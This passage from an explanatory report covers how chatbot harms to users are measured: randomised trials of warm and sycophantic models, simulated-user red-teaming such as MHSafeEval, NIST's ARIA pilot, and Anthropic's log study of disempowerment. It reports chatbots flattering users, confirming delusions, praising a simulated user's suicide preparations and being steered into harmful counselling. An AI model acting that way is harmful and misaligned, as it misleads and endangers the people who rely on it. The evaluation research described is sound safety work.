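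The average fall in loneliness, which Ophir and colleagues would rather treat as the trial's main result, is no safer a finding, because every group used ChatGPT and there is no way to know how lonely the participants would have been without it. Thomas, in *Texting a random stranger better for loneliness than talking to a chatbot*, describes a later experiment in which college students who messaged a chatbot every day for two weeks became about 2% less lonely, but so did students who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Those who messaged another student became about 9% less lonely. Without a comparison group, the 2% would have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot.

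Ophir and colleagues concede that a month of light use can't show that chatbots are safe either. They recommend trials that randomly vary how much people use chatbots.

### Larger trials of repeated use

Later trials have been larger, though not much longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

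In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or politics. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Participants liked the warmer versions more at first, but this preference faded. In contrast, the effects of emotional conversations on reliance and disclosure grew over time. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice. All three measures in this table range from 0 to 100.

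| Difference between groups | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging the warm versions were than the cold ones | 11 points | 4 points |
| How much more people relied on the AI after emotional rather than political conversations | 7 points | 10 points |
| How much more comfortable they were sharing personal information after emotional conversations | 4 points | 9 points |

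People who used warm versions were also sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on average. This sadness rose in every group, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Yet Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks of use. They interpret the pattern as a split between liking and wanting, in which people seek out an experience more while enjoying it less.

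The trial also tested whether people find a model more appealing when it can adapt to them by drawing on their earlier conversations. Some participants had a model with this memory, and others had one without it. Over a month, memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model.

### Why users' approval can reward the wrong behaviour

Developers often train models on people's judgements of individual replies. Suppose the company shows users two replies to the man who is avoiding trains, one that reassures him and one that gently suggests he ride one stop with a friend. If most users prefer the reassurance, training will make such replies more common, regardless of whether the man can take a train a month later.

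A model can become sycophantic this way, as GPT-4o did with its April 2025 update. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people with more extreme political views, or less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. They also ran five studies with 3,075 people, mostly comparing a model that affirmed users' views with a neutral one that offered several perspectives.

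The longest study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their assigned model every other day. At the end, people with the sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, and people with the neutral model rated theirs at 5.70. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

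That effect is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. People with the sycophantic model did not spend less time with others. But they felt almost as well understood by the model as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. These participants did not become more humble about their opinions or feel better understood by other people.

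Participants felt increasingly understood by the model over the three weeks, even though the researchers erased the chat history after each conversation. The model remembered nothing, so the increase must have come from the participants or from what they chose to discuss. Kirk and colleagues found instead that participants felt less understood over time, and that the decline was fastest with the warmer versions. Perhaps agreement stays appealing for longer than warmth does, but this is a guess, because the trials also differed in their topics, schedules and questions.

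In another of the five studies, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabeled models, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic model received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance, so a company that picked its chatbot by this vote would have released that model. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to cite objective advice.

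Asking users whether a chatbot was helpful, instead of whether they liked it, might reveal some problems but would miss others. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants rated the warmer versions as more likeable but no more helpful. In the three-week sycophancy study, however, people rated conversations with the sycophantic model as more helpful too, so this question would not have exposed the problem.

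Waiting longer before asking is another partial remedy. Kirk and colleagues found that the warm versions' lead in engagement shrank by 62% over 20 sessions, so first impressions greatly overstated it. But users who return for months aren't necessarily better off. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it also said it looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, a measure that would count the man who avoids trains as a success.

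### People who benefit, and why they turn to chatbots

Benefits can also develop slowly, and a test of single answers would miss them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom saw the overall effect as positive. One woman said her companion's support helped her keep taking her medication. Another participant felt that her companion had helped her, but did not know whether it had given her the right answer or just "the answer I wanted to hear". People whose relationships went badly may have been less likely to take part.

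Some experiments suggest a benefit, at least in the short term. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites work in which conversations with an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when people felt heard. Du et al. (2025) reviewed chatbots for depression and found a modest improvement from those that follow fixed rules. They found no robust evidence for those built on language models, because the studies were too small.

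Other results count against the idea that companions are inherently addictive. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the 183 participants, the companion had made no overall difference to loneliness or to relationships with other people after 21 days, and that four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect, or a large one limited to a few people.

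The same person can also benefit from an AI system and become dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. A company that measured only loneliness or only dependence would miss either the harm or the benefit to these users.

It is hard to tell how much of this harm comes from the chatbot and how much from the reasons people turn to it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* describes earlier research suggesting a cycle in which lonely people use AI companions, lose touch with others, and become lonelier. Observational data can show that loneliness and use go together, but they rarely show how much each contributes to the other. Trials solve this by assigning people to a chatbot at random, but most participants are then people who would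 not have sought one out themselves.

A trial could instead recruit people who already talk to the health chatbot every night, and help a randomly chosen half cut down. If that half became less lonely than the rest over several months, heavy use was probably harming them. If they became lonelier and stayed that way, it was probably helping. The researchers would have to reduce use gradually and watch for distress. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study of Replika users who felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship.

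## Simulated users as a substitute for people

A trial that helped lonely people use a chatbot less would take months and need careful supervision. Evaluators can avoid both by having a language model play the user. This makes it easy to test a system over whole conversations, but the results indicate what would happen to real people only if the simulated user behaves as they do.

### How a simulated conversation works

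To test the health chatbot this way, the company would go through five steps.

1. Testers write a persona and a goal. The user might be a 58-year-old bus driver who has felt pressure in his chest since lunch, suspects indigestion, and wants to know whether he can finish his shift.
2. They give this description to a language model and instruct it to write the driver's messages. The chatbot receives only the messages, so it has to find out everything else by asking.
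3. The two models exchange messages until the driver reaches a decision or the conversation hits a set length.
4. A judge, usually another language model, grades the transcript, often against a checklist that neither of the other models has seen.
5. The testers repeat the process with other personas and goals.

The company can run thousands of these conversations without recruiting anyone. It can also test the old chatbot and the new one with the same simulated user, whereas a real patient who has had the conversation once already knows the advice. Testers can put a simulated user in any state they choose without hurting anyone, but no responsible researcher would send suicidal people to an untested chatbot.

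Unlike an automated attacker, a simulated user doesn't have to be trying to make the system fail. The driver, for example, only wants advice. Testers can also make the user hostile, which has a large effect on the results. In *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), adversarial simulated users raised the measured risk to 4.3 times the level for the baseline user.

### What simulated users have exposed

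An early large test covered AI agents that use tools, such as software for prescribing medicine or controlling a smart home. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ran 132 scenarios, each with five different simulated users. Some users were malicious, and others were benign but might cause trouble, for example by giving vague instructions. In more than 8,000 conversations with 12 models, the agents showed a safety risk 62% of the time. Malicious users manipulated agents into harmful actions, while benign users often helped the agents avoid risks by supplying information.

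The 62% is not a forecast for ordinary use, because the researchers chose difficult scenarios and counted a conversation as risky if it failed in any of five categories. GPT-4o also played the user, produced the tools' responses and judged the result, although the overall trends held when Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced it as user and judge. To check the simulation, people reviewed 100 random conversations and found the simulated user believable in 92% of them. That is a weak test of whether simulated users resemble real ones as a group, because a hundred simulated patients could each be believable and still mislead the company if they all mentioned the symptom that real patients tend to leave out.

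Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, simulated vulnerable users instead of hostile ones. They began with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot appeared to have contributed to serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 then wrote variations for people of different ages, genders and incomes, producing 2,160 scenarios. In each, the user's messages followed a clinical account of how the condition develops, from early signs to a crisis.

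Four models replied to these messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply made further harm more or less likely. It rated 53% of the replies as improving the situation and 37% as worsening it. GPT-5 did best, with 87% of its replies rated as improvements, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play and companionship. GPT-5 may have had an advantage, since it wrote the users' messages and a related model judged the replies.

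The models did relatively poorly at the earliest stage of a crisis, when the signs were subtle. Three of the four also did much worse at the most extreme stage, which only the homicide scenarios reached. They also missed some warning signs in between. In one suicide scenario, the user described setting the utility bills to pay automatically, writing down passwords, and putting the deed and insurance papers in a folder for a niece. Google's Gemma 3 praised these steps as practical and responsible. This finding doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated user was, because anyone who reads the exchange can see that the reply missed a warning sign.

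The simulation provides much less evidence about what chatbots do to people. GPT-5 had written all the user's messages in advance, so a user who received excellent advice at the first stage still got worse, as scripted. The judge saw a description of the scenario and one exchange at a time, without the earlier conversation, so it would have struggled to notice a slow pattern such as the health chatbot approving each step of a man's withdrawal from ordinary life. The human checks concerned plausibility. An author with a background in psychology examined a random sample of the scenarios, and the team reviewed a sample of the conversations.

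In the third test, the simulated users were adversarial but seemed like ordinary therapy clients. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 58 detailed psychological profiles to play, along with hidden instructions to get an AI counsellor to do a particular kind of harm, such as blaming the client or encouraging dependence. If a conversation of up to ten turns didn't produce the harm, a program revised the approach and tried again, up to five times. The attacks succeeded 91% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on which of eight models played the counsellor.

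Those rates partly reflect how the researchers counted. Without the revisions, the attacks succeeded 53% to 87% of the time. A conversation also counted as a failure if it reached the second of five severity levels, which the judge's instructions label "Minimal Concern". In one example at that level, a client says colleagues are deliberately leaving them out of meetings. The counsellor sympathises, then suggests there might be other explanations. Many human therapists would probably say something similar.

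The judge was also unreliable. Two experts reviewed 100 of the dialogues and agreed with its verdicts 87% and 80% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.33 and 0.39. When a second language model judged whether the replies were harmful, it agreed with the first between 41% and 62% of the time, depending on the counsellor, compared with the 50% expected if both had decided by coin toss.

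A more informative result from the same test is that the attack's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 98% to 16% when Lee and colleagues limited it to a single turn. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, and the same doubtful judge scored both versions, but a drop of that size supports the view that tests of single replies miss a lot. The result doesn't show that real clients would provoke the same failures. The experts had checked the judge's verdicts, not the simulated clients' behaviour, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that simulated clients may be less diverse and more predictable than real ones.

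### The simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues could compare simulated users with real ones directly, because they had already given the same task to 1,298 people. They had GPT-4o play every patient. They gave it a scenario and the two questions the participants had answered, and told it to act like someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. They adapted these instructions from the existing method they considered best, so this was a fair test of the approach at the time. They ran ten simulated patients for each combination of the ten scenarios and three models, for 300 conversations in total.

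The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people using the same models. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people. A company that had run only the simulation would have concluded that most patients could work out what might be wrong with them, when about two-thirds could not.

If simulated patients always did 26 points better than people, the company could subtract 26 from the simulated scores and still learn which cases gave people the most trouble. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model that related people's success on a scenario to simulated patients' success on it. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, people did too.

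| Model | Slope for the level of care | Slope for naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For the level of care, simulated patients' results were only weakly related to people's. With GPT-4o, the fitted line predicts that people would do only 33 percentage points better on a scenario that every simulated patient got right than on one that every simulated patient got wrong. For naming conditions, there was no sign of a relation. Each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, so a modest relation could have gone undetected, but the margins of error rule out a slope near 1.

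The simulated patients also varied very little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. If each patient independently had a 57% chance of choosing correctly, all ten would be right or all ten wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Differences in difficulty between scenarios would produce more agreement than that, but could hardly account for 26 combinations out of 30.

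This sameness is as serious a fault as the inflated average. Ten nearly identical conversations provide little more evidence than one, so the 300 conversations provided far less evidence than 300 varied ones would have. Simulated patients who are too alike also leave out the patients who most need attention. If every simulated patient with the dangerous headache mentions its sudden onset, the company won't see the bad advice that GPT-4o gave to a real participant who didn't mention it.

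A test with so little variation can't measure gradual progress either. Suppose the company changes the health chatbot to ask one more question, and the share of real patients who choose the right care for a scenario rises from 40% to 50%. The simulated patients' score can't rise if all ten were already choosing correctly, and it may not rise if all ten were failing, because the extra question may not be enough to change any of their answers.

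The simulated patients were probably so similar because one model played all of them from the same instructions, with access to the full scenario. GPT-4o also has a lot of medical knowledge, and telling it to act as if it didn't may not have stopped it from picking out the facts that mattered. Giving each patient a different background and way of writing might make them less alike.

### Comparisons in other tasks

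That approach has worked fairly well outside medicine. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated users with people, using 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. The best simulated users had profiles covering a person's background and message style, and their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human judgements on both tasks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This is good enough to help a developer shortlist assistants. But a student who wants help with an equation usually knows what to ask, while the Oxford participants had trouble working out what to say.

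Two studies from 2026 are less encouraging. Both used τ-bench, a set of tasks in which an AI agent serves customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people, who worked through 165 tasks, with 31 simulators, some of them specialised. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and showed too little of the frustration and ambiguity of real customers. Agents succeeded more often with the simulated customers, who also gave more favourable feedback than people did.

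For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, so two companies could get different results for the same agent. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, so no single correction would fix the scores. Simulated customers were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

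The last result casts doubt on simulated comparisons between groups. In the crisis simulations, the odds that a reply would help were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults. But GPT-5 simulated the elderly users, and real elderly people may write differently. A company that used simulated patients to check whether its chatbot treats everyone equally could get the wrong answer for the groups it was worried about.

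### Static tests built from principles

Testers can avoid simulating a person by deciding in advance how a chatbot should behave towards people, then checking its replies. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *EUDAIMONIA* for social harms that can develop over months. After consulting psychologists, trust-and-safety practitioners and earlier research, they wrote a design code with three principles: a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect relationships between people, and not prolong conversations at the user's expense.

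They turned these principles into specific requirements. For example, a chatbot should not flatter users without being asked, claim to have a body or a daily routine, or offer itself as a replacement for human company. The test consists of 969 opening messages and 3,147 checks on the replies. People sent 322 of the messages to ChatGPT. Language models produced the other 647 by rewriting real messages to make violations more likely.

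Of the 26 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.7 violated the fewest checks (13.8%) and Grok 3, released 19 months earlier, violated the most (67.3%). GPT-6 Astra (19.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%) both violated more than Grok 4.7, although they score higher on a general index of ability. One of the most common failures was not telling users that they were talking to an AI when they seemed to be treating it as a real person. The ranking barely changed when models from other companies judged the responses, so this measurement is much more reliable than the one in *MHSafeEval*.

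Huang and colleagues also kept 229 longer conversations unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. The tested model receives a real conversation up to a certain message and writes the next reply. Violations were more common in these conversations, partly because each model had several chances to break a requirement. The ranking was similar to the one for opening messages, with a rank correlation of 0.73. However, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth place to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, drops that a company testing only first replies would have missed.

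Even the longer conversations can't show how a user would respond to the tested model, because the user's next message is a reply to what ChatGPT wrote at the time. If the tested model suggests calling a friend, the conversation continues as if it hadn't.

Huang and colleagues say that a violation of the code marks behaviour that earlier work links to risk, not a demonstrated harm. That link is better supported for some requirements than for others. The trials of warm and sycophantic chatbots lend some support to the rules against claiming to have feelings and always deferring to users. The code also tells chatbots not to say "we" as if they were human, and it is harder to see how that habit alone would do much damage. An overall violation rate counts both kinds of violation equally.

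In a test reported in *EUDAIMONIA*, seven members of the research group looked at pairs of messages and tried to pick the one a real person had written. When the other message was a machine rewrite that had passed a filter for naturalness, they were right only 29% of the time, so they usually mistook the machine's version for the real one. If people find artificial messages more convincing than genuine ones, asking them whether a simulated user is believable is a poor way to validate it.

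### What a substitute has to show

Neither method needs much validation when the aim is to find bad replies. If a simulated patient gets the health chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, a doctor can confirm the problem from the transcript. Both methods need more validation when a company uses the results in place of a human study, because the company is then making a claim about what people will do.

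Before relying on simulated patients, the company should run the same task with real ones and compare the outcome it cares about. The averages should be similar, but the simulated patients should also fail on the same cases and vary about as much as real patients do, within each group the company intends to serve. Above all, they should respond to changes in the chatbot as real patients do. If real patients do better with a version that asks more questions, simulated patients should too.

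A single correct prediction of that kind could be luck, since a coin toss would get the direction right half the time. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Simulated patients would need a comparable record before the chatbot's developer could use them to decide which version to release. The developer would also have to repeat the comparison periodically, because both the chatbot and the model playing the patient will change. Success in maths tutoring would not be evidence that simulated patients give accurate predictions about chest pain.

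A static test needs an experiment that links the behaviour it counts to an effect on people, and evidence that systems with less of the behaviour have less of the effect. Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation show why that evidence is needed. In conversations about public policy, people did not change their minds more often when there were more manipulative cues, so a developer who had halved the number of cues might not have protected anyone.

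These comparisons are practical for everyday medical questions but much harder for suicidal crises or months of growing dependence. Simulation is most attractive in those cases because experiments with people would be dangerous or slow. A company could still compare its simulated users with real people who had been through a crisis and agreed to share their conversations. That would show whether the two groups write alike and whether the chatbot fails them in similar ways, but not whether the real people would have done better with different replies.

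## Field tests and monitoring of systems in use

A company that doubts its simulated patients behave like real ones can observe real ones. Before release, it can run a field test, in which a small number of people use the system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions. Researchers record what happens and can question the participants afterwards. After release, the company can monitor the conversations of everyone who uses the product. This can cover millions of conversations, but the company usually learns nothing about the users beyond what they type.

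### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried fixed prompts, adversarial testing and a field test on the same applications. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes this pilot, known as ARIA 0.1. Five organisations submitted seven applications for one or more of three tasks. The tasks were to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around a person's diet, and help plan a trip.

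These everyday tasks stood in for more serious risks. According to NIST (2025), spoilers represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold, forbidden ingredients represented personalisation failures such as harmful bias, and invented travel facts represented confident false statements.

The meal planner illustrates the three levels of testing. The fixed prompts were eight messages about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with complications such as a nut allergy, a guest with coeliac disease and a $50 budget. Adversarial testers tried to get recipes with forbidden ingredients, or to make the application withhold recipes it should have given. NIST counted either result as a failure, so an application could not score well by refusing everything. Field testers planned a meal around their own diet or preferences, chatted until they felt they had what they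 needed, and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combined their labels with the testers' own answers to produce example scores for three applications. It reports 51 adversarial testers, 19 field testers and 196 annotated sessions. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application is unreliable or fails to do its job.

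| Test | Meal planner | TV application |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | 2.29 |
| Adversarial testing | 3.39 | 3.55 |
| Field test | 2.80 | 4.29 |
| Annotators' part of the field test score | 3.56 | 3.58 |
| Users' part of the field test score | 2.03 | 5.00 |

The meal planner looked riskiest on the fixed prompts and least risky in the field test, while the TV application showed the opposite pattern. The travel application scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 in adversarial testing and 2.36 in the field test. In the field tests, users were more satisfied than annotators with the meal planner and less satisfied with the TV application.

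The scores in the table can be compared within each application, but NIST warns that comparisons between applications are not meaningful because each performed a different task. The scores are examples of what such an evaluation could produce, and they have no margins of error. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* also rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification.

### Why the three levels disagreed

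Some of the disagreement comes from how NIST combined the answers. The TV application's users gave it middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which became risk scores of 5.00. Their risk scores for accuracy (1.67) and spoilers (0.00) were much lower. NIST took the median of these five scores, which is 5.00, but used the mean for the annotators. The mean of the users' scores is 3.33, slightly below the annotators' 3.58, so the apparent finding that users were harsher than annotators depends on the choice of average. Using the mean for both groups also lowers the field test score from 4.29 to 3.46, just below the score for adversarial testing.

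The levels also used partly different questions. Annotators answered five questions at every level, and a comparison limited to those five is fairer:

| Test | Meal planner, shared questions | TV application, shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 | 2.29 |
| Adversarial testing | 3.41 | 3.74 |
| Field test | 2.84 | 2.88 |

The TV application now does worst under attack, as one might expect, but the meal planner still does far worse on eight ordinary prompts than against people trying to break it.

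To explain why the field test found less risk than the fixed prompts, Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may respond poorly to automated prompts sent one at a time, or that the prompts may not resemble how people plan meals. The first explanation can't account for most of the gap, because annotators also gave the field test dialogues a much lower risk score (2.84) than the fixed prompts (6.30). The second is plausible because two of the prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant", which would make little sense without the earlier messages. The gap may also be mostly chance, since the high scores come from very few dialogues.

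Those few dialogues determined the meal planner's overall score. NIST set each application's overall score to the highest of its three level scores, which gave the meal planner 6.30, whereas averaging them would have given 4.16. Taking the highest score is cautious, because a good field test result can't offset a bad result at another level, but it makes the overall score depend on a single level, even if that level was poorly measured.

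Annotators could not always tell whether an application had broken its rules. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. "Yes" made up 29% of the definite answers, and 18% of a smaller set of answers that NIST describes as calibrated.

Users can't always recognise a failure either. The typical field tester strongly disagreed that the TV application had revealed spoilers, but annotators found that it had sometimes broken its rules during the test. It may have broken them only by withholding harmless information. But someone asking about an unfamiliar series may also read a spoiler without realising it gives away a later twist. A patient may also not notice that a health chatbot has left out a warning.

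The pilot got closer to real use than a test with fixed prompts could, but it measured opinions and intentions rather than outcomes. In the questionnaire, field testers said how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. NIST would have had to contact them again after the meal to find out whether the advice was good.

### Staged release

A company can release a new version in stages to limit the damage from problems that its tests missed. It might give the new health chatbot to 1% of users for a week, check for trouble, and then extend it to 10% and eventually to everyone. A problem found in the first stage would have reached only a hundredth of the people it could have affected. If people have ten million conversations with the chatbot a day, the first stage produces 100,000 a day. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times on the first day, whereas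 a test of 3,000 random conversations would have about a 74% chance of missing it.

If the company randomly chooses the 1% of users who get the new version, the users who keep the old one form a control group. If users of the new version ask what a reply meant twice as often as the control group, the new version is probably the cause, since outside events such as news would affect both groups. Few other kinds of monitoring allow such a conclusion.

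However, the comparison covers only what the company records. Users in OpenAI's small trial of the April 2025 GPT-4o update seemed to like it, and the trial did not reveal its sycophancy. A short trial also can't detect harm that takes months to develop. A company looking for dependence would have to keep a random group of users on the old version long after everyone else had switched.

### Reports from users and doctors

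People also report problems by using a button in the app, filing a complaint, or telling a doctor or journalist. A good report can show that a particular kind of harm happens. The case of the man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide was published, so any developer can now check how its chatbot answers questions about cutting down on chloride.

Such reports are weak evidence of how often harm occurs. Bromide poisoning is rare and dramatic enough for doctors to write about. If a chatbot leads a hundred people to take slightly too much of a common painkiller and they all recover, perhaps nobody will report it. Press attention can also increase the number of reports, even if the chatbot is no more dangerous than before.

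Because doctors see the injury and the company holds the conversation, a useful reporting system would let a patient send evidence of both to the same investigator. The company could then search its records for similar conversations to find out whether the case was unusual.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

A search like that raises a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things they would not want an employee to read. Anthropic addresses this with a tool, originally named Clio, that has a language model read the conversations and shows researchers only totals and general descriptions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used it in *Who's in Charge?* to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025.

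Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone holding false beliefs, making moral judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. Researchers can rarely see these effects in a transcript, so the team mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could have such an effect.

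The analysis had four steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as a user in crisis or one who treated Claude as an authority. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret.
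3. Opus wrote a short summary of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. A program grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone.

Severe potential was rare. The rates in the table come from the paper and from Anthropic's own summary of it.

| What the conversation could distort | An example of severe potential | Rate of severe potential | Rate of signs that harm had occurred |
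|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of harm could be more common than severe potential in the bottom row because the last column also includes conversations with moderate potential. Roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs contained signs that the user had adopted a false belief. In one group, users who suspected they were under surveillance received replies such as "CONFIRMED" and built more elaborate theories on them. In another, people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them.

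Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. But the rate depends heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The average for a general assistant would therefore probably understate the rate for a chatbot that discusses only health.

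### How accurate the ratings are

To validate Opus's ratings, Sharma and colleagues compared them with human ones. More than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". For beliefs, moderate ratings were about five times as common as severe ones. If 500 conversations were truly moderate and 100 severe, and Opus's only mistake was to rate 10% of the moderate ones as severe, it would report 150 severe conversations instead of 100, even though every rating was within one level of the correct one.

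Other errors push the figures down. The first step lost a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Signs of harm are also likely to be undercounted, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not give precise rates. They also found some clear mistakes, including one where the classifier for users who submit to Claude's authority flagged people who had ordered Claude to call them "Master".

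The ratings are more useful for finding patterns than for estimating an exact rate. An error of 50% would not explain why so many more conversations about relationships were flagged than conversations about software. Even so, a person should check some conversations with users' permission, especially since one Claude model was judging the behaviour of others.

### What users' ratings missed

Claude's users share a conversation's text with Anthropic when they give it a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same disempowerment ratings to more than 500,000 of these conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a thumbs up more often than average, for every kind of distortion.

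Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This makes sense because people who regret a message know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe in a conspiracy think the chatbot helped them discover it. A company that waited for complaints would hear about the first problem far more often than the second.

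Moderate and severe potential also became more common in these conversations over the year. The increase began to accelerate around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary errors for users to complain about, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. The sample includes only people who chose to rate a conversation, so the trend may not hold for Claude's users as a whole.

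Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would correct the problem. Developers often steer a chatbot's training with a preference model, which predicts the replies that people will favour. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the researchers generated 32 replies and used a standard preference model to choose among them. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. On these prompts, the preference model would therefore not have fixed the problem or made it much worse.

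### What conversation logs leave out

The study had no control group. A man who tells Claude that his neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and might have found encouragement on a web forum if Claude had refused. Researchers can see from the log that Claude agreed with him, but to learn whether that strengthened his belief, they would need to compare similar people who talked to different versions of the model, as the trials of sycophantic chatbots did.

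Most consequences also happen outside the chat. If a user with chest pain receives good advice and stops typing, the log is the same whether he then calls an ambulance or goes to bed. The company could ask him a week later, but the people harmed most would be the least likely to answer.

Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, which protects privacy but hides anything that builds up across conversations. Each of the four conversations in which the health chatbot approved a man's gradual withdrawal might have been rated "none" or "mild". Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which work mainly on individual exchanges, and proposes to study patterns in each user's behaviour. That would make slow harm easier to detect, but the company would have to keep and link more of what users tell it. The OpenAI and MIT research on heavy ChatGPT users shows that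 such studies are possible.

Even a perfect analysis of logs finds harm only after it has happened, so it can protect later users but not the people whose logs were analyzed.

### Who controls the data

Outsiders normally can't check any of this. Anthropic notes that a few companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and that the analyses they publish often address the companies' own questions. Public collections of conversations exist, but they contain more casual use than is typical.

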